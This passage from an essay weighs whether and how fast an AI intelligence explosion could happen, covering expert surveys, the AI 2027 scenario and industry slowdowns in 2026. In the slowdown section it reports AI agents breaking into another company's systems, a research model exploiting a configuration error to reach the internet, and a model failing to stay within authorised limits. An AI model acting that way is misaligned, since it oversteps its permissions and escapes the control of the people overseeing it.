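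Seth separates the question of consciousness from that of intelligence. People tend to assume that machines will become conscious once they are clever enough, because the two go together in humans, but Seth regards this as a bias. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could produce systems that surpass us at every intellectual task and experience nothing. The lack of experience wouldn't make an AI researcher any worse at research, but it would matter a great deal morally, for example in deciding whether it is wrong to delete a million copies of one.

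Critics of Seth's view reply that consciousness depends on how a system organises information, not on what it is made of. Neither side has a test that the other accepts, but forecasting AI progress doesn't require one.

### "We don't understand the mind, so we can't build one"

Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. This is a counterexample to the common argument that if nobody understands how the mind works, nobody can build one, let alone one that improves itself.

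In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher John Storrs Hall (2007) uses evolution to defend the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. AI researchers had called this idea the bootstrap fallacy because of their experience with earlier programs. In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote two programs, AM and Eurisko, that searched for new concepts and at first seemed to do well, but both stopped making progress. Hall observes that evolution also searches and then builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some method of search that keeps working as its products become more complicated.

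Neural networks are a second counterexample. Developers write the training procedure but usually can't explain how the trained network produces a particular answer. Yet they have built systems that write most of the code at one of the leading AI companies. Human skill isn't well understood either. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* notes that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain plays chess, "least of all Kasparov himself", so people who insist that it works quite differently from Deep Blue have no evidence.

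Both examples show that understanding isn't necessary, but it may still help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI's post quotes, compares AI with flight. Aeroplanes had been flying for a century before anyone could make one land on a branch, as birds do. More computing power wasn't enough, because engineers first had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. Still, aeroplanes flew faster and farther than birds long before that. Whether ignorance holds back AI research depends on whether the missing abilities, like landing on a branch, require understanding that researchers don't yet have.

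Ignorance can also slow progress without stopping it. Evolution produced intelligence without any understanding, but this took billions of years and an immense number of organisms. Developers who don't know why a method works have to find better ones by trial and error, and every trial uses computing power. AI systems that understood their own workings no better than we do would depend on experiments in the same way, and a shortage of computing power would slow them more. They might need far fewer experiments if they came to understand themselves well. Progress in explaining neural networks could therefore affect the speed of an intelligence explosion, although nobody knows by how much.

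### "We don't understand the mind, so nothing rules an explosion out"

The opposite inference is just as common. Some people conclude that we should expect machines to go far beyond the human level because nobody has found a principle that limits them to it. The premise is reasonable, but it only establishes that an intelligence explosion is possible as far as we know. The less we understand about intelligence, the weaker even that conclusion becomes, because there could be a barrier we haven't noticed.

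Hall's paper illustrates how much the step from possible to probable leaves out. He asks whether there is a level of learning ability above which a system can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees are below it, since they will never build an artificial chimpanzee. An individual human may be just below it. But the scientific community seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, and Hall reasons that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that works like a scientific community. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that progress would be fast, because the scientific community has needed centuries to learn what it knows. Hall also notes that being able to create a mind equal to one's own doesn't imply being able to create a better one.

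MIRI's post describes a similar mistake about dates. Brooks cited a study of past predictions to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and then told people to relax because it was so far away. Kaj Sotala, a co-author of the study, answered that if nobody knows, we shouldn't be confident that it is either near or far. The post illustrates this with flight. An educated person in 1850 knew of many failed attempts to fly and had good reason for doubt, but no grounds for saying that success was centuries away. The Wright brothers flew 53 years later. Someone who predicted flight within a lifetime in 1750 might have given much the same reasons as someone who predicted it in 1850, but would have been wrong.

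Forecasters should therefore allow for a wider range of outcomes, both slower and faster. Good research judgement may depend on an ability that current training methods can't produce. The feedback loop could then stall for decades, even if algorithmic efficiency grows quickly. Or it may depend on a way of learning that nobody has found yet but that would be simple to add, in which case one round of improvement could bring a much larger gain than any so far. We don't know enough about intelligence to say how likely either case is. Even without a theory of the mind, though, we can bound how fast an explosion could go by counting chips, timing training runs and measuring how much an extra researcher contributes.

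## Whether people will choose to let it happen

Chips, training times and research productivity limit how fast an intelligence explosion could go, but people decide how to use the chips. Chalmers thought disinclination and active prevention were the most likely reasons an explosion would not happen. Vinge thought prevention would fail because anyone who held back would let someone else get there first. If Vinge was right, forecasters need to consider only the technical obstacles. Otherwise they also have to predict what companies and governments will do.

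### Why stopping might be impossible

The first pressure to continue is financial. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, points out that a company whose model surpassed its own best researchers would have a tremendous incentive to automate its research. A competitor that refused to do the same would fall behind, so every company might keep going even if all of them would prefer the whole industry to slow down.

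Governments are in a similar position. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

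Restraint is harder when there are more competitors. Suppose five companies could each start an intelligence explosion, and each has an 80% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is about 33%. In practice they watch one another, so one company's restraint can make it easier for the others to slow down, and its refusal can make it harder.

A halt would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but its chips can switch between serving customers and testing new algorithms. Ojha notes in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause coordinated across companies and countries. Without verification, each participant would have to trust rivals who could gain a great deal by cheating.

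Some of the people involved may not want to stop. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Others strongly dispute that view, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that one company could prevent an explosion by abstaining. They don't make an explosion inevitable, because a rival would still need the chips and the skill to take that company's place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and that the United States has ways of managing the risk of being overtaken. A leader whose nearest rival is a year behind can slow down for several months and still be ahead.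 The race argument also implies that companies won't slow down when doing so hurts them, but some did in 2026.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy follows the race argument: the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI slowed its model development in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and said the new security work had brought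 "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic announced that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). More than 1,100 laboratory employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

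Later that month, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, to find weaknesses it could repair. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, which had found further vulnerabilities in a separate review, said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs of these. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release does less to slow the feedback loop than pausing training, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

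On 30 November Amodei announced the last and longest delay. Anthropic had put off pre-training, the main stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued in the meantime and will make up for some of the lost time.

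These decisions show that companies can slow down despite competition. The companies gave up time, and Lotz notes that both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. But most of the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. If Anthropic lost six full weeks every year but otherwise progressed at twice its old pace, as METR estimates, it would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress a year as before.

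Other changes could slow research for longer. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less of that work. Neither change would stop a strong feedback loop, but a loop close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could fall below it.

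### Preventing an explosion without stopping AI

Most of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted something between full speed and a complete halt, though the case for inevitability often treats those as the only options. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "progress will still seem fast" after the slowdown he proposed. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not adding a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On this interpretation, supporters of a slowdown could have better chatbots and new medicines and still avoid an intelligence explosion.

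People could slow an intelligence explosion by making each round of improvement take longer. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving its successors. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with exceptions for safety work. He compares the measure to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

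A 14-day wait makes a three-month round about 15% longer but triples the length of a one-week round. It therefore has little effect today and would matter most in a very fast takeoff. If the wait applied to every round, there could be at most 26 rounds a year, which would rule out singular growth as long as each round brought a finite gain.

The longer wait would also make it harder to compress years of progress into months. A company with three-month rounds can fit two into six months and spread three years of progress, a 27-fold gain, over them. With an extra 60 to 90 days, only one round would fit, and it would have to produce the whole gain.

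Such a rule would have gaps. The previous model could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might split one large advance into several small ones to stay below the limit for "much more capable". Anthropic's version is voluntary, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

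Mowshowitz would like Amodei to treat "infeasible and undesirable" as two separate questions: whether everyone could be brought to agree to a pause, and whether a pause would be good if they did. The distinction also matters for forecasting, because better verification could persuade someone who rejects a pause only because rivals would ignore it, but not someone who thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay.

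### Power, money and permission

An explosion also depends on people outside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital could limit the growth of computing power, and that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

Data centres are the most visible place to apply such limits, since they need land, grid connections and permits. Some developers have already cancelled data-centre projects, but a cancellation slows AI only if the company can't build elsewhere, and it mainly affects the feedback loops that depend on new hardware. A software-driven explosion could happen on chips that are already running. To prevent that, a government would have to control how companies use their existing data centres, which is harder than refusing permission for a new one.

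Investors could withhold money, but so far they have not. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, although UA.News notes that a broker recommended them that day and that they joined a major index. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punish a company for slowing down.

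A slowdown might suit the leading companies. The journalist Reed Albergotti, quoted by UA.News, argues that because each more capable model costs so much more than the last, a slower race would make it easier to see how the companies will become profitable. Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. This is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but if slowing down is profitable, it is also more likely to happen. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, which would probably reduce his company's chip sales.

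Permission is the most uncertain of these. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A government could remove that doubt by imposing the same limits on everyone. But President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Days later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and they don't limit the pace of research.

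That could change. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. But legislation is slow, and an explosion that took only months could be over before a legislature finished debating it. Chan and colleagues similarly warn, in a passage Olson (2026) quotes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Governments are therefore more likely to prevent an explosion if they have rules in force beforehand.

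### Forecasts that depend on decisions and change them

If the outcome depends on decisions, forecasters have to state which decisions they assume. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion has a 60% chance if governments impose no limits and a 10% chance if they impose effective ones. If both courses are equally probable, the overall chance is 35%, so an explosion isn't likely overall even though it would be likely without limits.

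People who say "if nobody acts" usually mean that companies keep choosing to automate AI research and nobody prevents them. Calling this the default makes it easy to forget that it depends on companies deciding to buy the chips, assign them to research and let AI systems do the work. An explosion would not happen if everyone did nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that an explosion becomes far more probable if companies choose to automate AI research.

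A published forecast can also influence the decisions it is about. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* leads people to take precautions, so that the true chance of an intelligence explosion becomes 0.8 − 0.5*p*. Publishing a forecast of 80% would then reduce the chance to 40%, and the only forecast that would still be correct after publication is about 53%. The equation is made up, and nobody knows how strongly people would react. But the people who run AI companies read these forecasts, so publishing them may well have some effect.

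Believing that an explosion is inevitable can also help to bring it about. A company that believes this has a reason to get there first, and if several companies reason the same way, their efforts make an explosion more likely. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He was writing about catastrophe, but the same can be true of a belief in an inevitable explosion. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt great urgency both to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

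People can react to AI progress itself, even without a forecast. Amodei gave the speed of AI progress since the summer of 2026 as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. Extending the current trend will overestimate the chance of an explosion if faster progress makes companies and governments more cautious, and underestimate it if they race harder instead.

Government limits would also make forecasts harder to judge. If governments impose strict limits and no explosion follows, a forecaster who called one likely can claim that the warning worked, and a sceptic can claim that an explosion was never going to happen. A forecast that assumed no such limits would remain untested.

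## What experts and forecasters say, and how their forecasts have fared

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, assuming science continues without major disruption. The instructions added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." This sets aside most of the decisions that could prevent an intelligence explosion, so the answers are closer to estimates of what AI will be able to do than of what people will let it do.

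### What AI researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts is a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In 2023, 299 of its 2,778 respondents judged a short version of the explosion argument. It supposes that AI systems do nearly all research and development, so that better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated the chance that the argument was broadly correct:

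| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of "about even" in 2023, the same as in 2016 and 2022. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents put the chance at about even or higher, compared with 53% in 2023. The 2023 median would have been "unlikely" if about ten people had chosen that answer instead of "about even".

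These answers are about an argument for what the loop *could* do once AI already does nearly all the research. A researcher could think the argument quite likely to be correct and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research, or that the loop will run that fast. The answers are therefore not a 50% forecast of an explosion.

AI Impacts asked another 298 people a question closer to a forecast. It told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate of the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. A third group of 282 estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions over the same periods, and their medians were 10% and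 60%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but thought it had a substantial chance of happening.

Even the 20% is an imperfect guide to the chance of an intelligence explosion, because the explosion could be over before the two years in the question begin if AI takes over AI research before it can do every other job.

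The wording of such questions can affect the answers more than the respondents' views do. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest AI Impacts survey, gives 2042 as the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 56 years later. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they predate nearly all the evidence on AI agents in research.

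### A threefold acceleration before 2029

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, worked with METR on a more precise question. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports answers from eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

METR's question was about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. METR asked for the chance that effective compute would grow at least as many times over in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. A year of progress at the old pace would then take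 four months. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

An acceleration of this size would be at the mild end of what counts as an intelligence explosion. It would count even if it came from a surge in spending on chips rather than from AI, although both groups thought a large acceleration in chips was unlikely. The two years would have to begin by the end of 2026 to end before 2029. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but that does not settle the question, because the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure and baseline.

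METR then asked participants to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts evidently thought that AI could do better than humans on month-long projects and still be far from replacing human researchers.

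The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration of AI did not close the gap. The superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention. METR calls the results only suggestive, and there were only eight experts, so their median is the average of the two middle answers.

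### Human-level AI, automated research and what comes after

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a much larger panel of highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists, technical staff at AI companies and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their peers. It must do so on at least 90% of that person's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

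The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. News reports tend to give the date without that condition, but combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

According to The Decoder in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

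But the 2028 and 2050 dates refer to different events. AI could take over AI research, where a computer can check much of the work, decades before it outperforms highly skilled lawyers and managers. A company could also use such a system privately long before anyone can buy it. Neither date is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Someone who agreed with Clark could still expect progress to slow after 2028 because ideas get harder to find or because there are too few chips for experiments.

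The term recursive self-improvement causes the same confusion. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 26.2% said that AI could already improve itself in this way, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 2.9% said it never would. The poll defined the term as an AI system helping to build a better version of itself, which could continue the process with little human intervention. It left readers to decide how much intervention counts as little, so people who agree on the facts about today's coding agents could answer differently.

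Even professional forecasters have misinterpreted their own numbers. In 2025 FRI asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, and experts gave the rapid one 23%. FRI at first reported this as a probability. According to a correction recorded in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, participants had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, so someone convinced that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose rapid.

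### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) shows more of the reasoning behind such answers. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so earlier, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers described an explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They asked whether participants expected this and which parts they doubted, but did not ask for probabilities.

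Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though someone can hold that view and still think an explosion unlikely. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven participants cited computing power as a limit, and five cited data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from knowing what is worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

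Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through step-by-step improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. One explanation is that company staff see new models earlier and have seen past objections turn out to be wrong. But participants also pointed out that companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and that investors reward big promises.

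Academics have incentives too. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher worried about reputation or funding may keep quiet about an explosion for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. The division was not complete, however, because one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and already under way.

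The sample also favoured people who had thought about the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. They found some by searching for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. Sampling this way is sensible for collecting arguments, but it gives a poor estimate of how common an opinion is.

An influential earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), had a similar problem. It reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. People who choose to work on general intelligence may be inclined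 to think it is close.

AI Impacts avoids this by writing to everyone it can reach who published at the leading conferences, and in 2023 it offered each participant $50. But only 15% responded that year, and 10% in the 2024 edition. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to build its list. The survey therefore misses many of the people who know unreleased models best and have the most money at stake.

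Superforecasters have less to gain from any particular answer, but they earned their title mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. No one knows whether that skill carries over to a new kind of technological change.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems carry out research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027. They then run open-ended research programmes on thousands of chips, and by about the end of the year they are improving themselves faster than people can follow. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

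The story rests on two separate forecasts. One is the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the programming work of an AI company better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates this in two ways:

- One method extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task that a superhuman coder would have to manage. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* adds the requirement that the AI be at least as quick and cheap as a person.
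- The other method starts from the date when AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, and adds time for the gap between a benchmark and real work at a company.

In April 2025 co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast was 2027 by the time-horizon method and 2028 by the other method, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 and 2025 to beyond 2050, respectively. *AI 2027* gives no single probability for its whole scenario. The year in its title is the most likely single year for an explosion, not the date by which one had even odds, so the title alone suggests a much more confident forecast than the one in the paper.

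The other forecast covers the takeoff after the superhuman coder arrives, through further milestones ending in superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divides by how much AI speeds up progress at that stage. It puts the speed-up at 5 times for a superhuman coder, 25 times for a superhuman AI researcher, and eventually about 2,000 times. A gap that would take people ten years would take two years with a 5-times speed-up and less than five months with a 25-times speed-up.

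The takeoff model is therefore only as reliable as those multipliers, which are judgements and assume that a shortage of experimental compute won't slow research much. If the shortage limited the speed-up to fivefold, several of the later steps would each take years.

The most detailed criticism concerns the arrival date. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to a version of the time-horizon method that assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at one hour or one second. The assumption therefore guarantees singular growth. The blogger found little justification for it and a poor fit between the curve and past data.

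The dates have since moved. A revised time-horizon model in May 2025 put Lifland's median at 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same group's December update, put the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than in April. Most of that shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, not from new evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Because changes to the model can move the forecast by years, it is much less certain than any one of its dates suggests.

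An early grading of the scenario found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and a later assessment raised this to between 70% and 90%. If the timetable stretched in proportion, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would come about three years after it at 65%, and between 2.2 and 2.9 years after it at the higher figures. That is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction, but the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, so they hardly tested the multipliers, which only matter once AI does most of the research.

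### Forecasts that were too slow and forecasts that were too fast

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time FRI published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. The miss is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

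FRI had also found, in a 2025 study of three older benchmarks, that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The panel's experts did so again in spring 2026, when they predicted that by the end of the year, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be those that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The dates in AI Impacts' surveys have also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2042 in the 2024 edition.

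People who forecast the arrival of vastly superior machines have usually predicted it too early. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. In the 1960 population model, the population became infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without this happening. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen. Amodei's forecast in the same article, of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, has a year left. His forecast about AI-written code came true, but later than he predicted.

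Moving the panels' dates earlier and the enthusiasts' dates later is probably a sound correction for forecasts of benchmark scores and the automation of coding. It doesn't work for an explosion, because the two groups were wrong about different things. Experts who underestimated a programming test misjudged how fast a trend would continue, and Good misjudged when someone would build the machine. An explosion would be a break in the trend, and a forecaster who extended every benchmark curve perfectly could still miss it or expect one that never comes.

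The outcome will give only limited evidence about which group to trust. On METR's question, the experts gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8%. If it doesn't happen, a reader who initially trusted the two groups equally should favour the superforecasters by about 53 to 47, because they put the chance of that outcome at 92% and the experts put it at 80%. If it does happen, the same reader should favour the experts by about 71 to 29.

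## How to get from a possible scenario to a probability, and how to act on it

A reader who doesn't want to choose between the experts and the superforecasters can try to estimate the probability from the conditions an intelligence explosion has to meet. The five main conditions are that AI takes over AI research, its research effort grows fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, no bottleneck stalls it, each round of improvement is short enough, and people let it continue. An explosion by this route needs all five, so their probabilities multiply.

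### Multiplying the steps

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

Someone who gives every step an 80% chance should therefore think the whole chain unlikely. Raising each step to 90% would make an explosion more likely than not, yet few people could say which of the two figures matches their own belief.

The multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. This matters because the steps may share a cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard for machines, and each of the five steps has a 98% chance if it is easy and a 62% chance if it is hard. Each step still has an average chance of 80%, and multiplying the five averages gives 33%. But all five steps succeed 90% of the time in the easy case and 9% in the hard one, so the overall chance is 50%.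 Dependence can also lower the overall chance, for example if rapid progress through the first four steps alarms governments and makes the fifth less likely.

The 50% average describes neither case. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates raises this problem about a different event, a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. His best estimate of that risk is about 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and he prefers to show the whole range. Someone who must act before learning which case is real still needs the average, while the gap between 9% and 90% indicates how valuable it would be to find out first.

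A chain also covers only one route. If a separate route through better chips had an independent 20% chance, the total would rise from 33% to 46%. The real increase would be smaller, because both routes need AI that is good at research and so tend to succeed or fail together.

Yudkowsky has warned that people can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. One such win doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the method was flawed because a candidate who had survived four stages would have proved much stronger than Silver expected, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%.

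The same thing can happen with an intelligence explosion. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, about a third of what five steps give. A forecaster who splits each of the five steps in two, without changing any beliefs, has to raise the average per step to 89% to get the same answer, which is easy to forget. The forecaster can check the result by building a chain for the opposite outcome, in which the software loop fades, the chip loop is too slow, nobody finds a much better way for machines to learn, and so on. If both chains end in small numbers, at least one of them is wrong, because one of the two outcomes has to happen.

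### Why a detailed story seems likely

People often skip the multiplication and judge a scenario by how easily they can picture it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

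Professional forecasters made this mistake too. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, so the combined scenario was more convincing even though requiring both events made it less probable.

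Readers can overestimate the probability of a month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027*, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. Writing scenarios is still worthwhile because it makes the writers check whether their assumptions fit together, but a story's coherence is not a measure of its probability.

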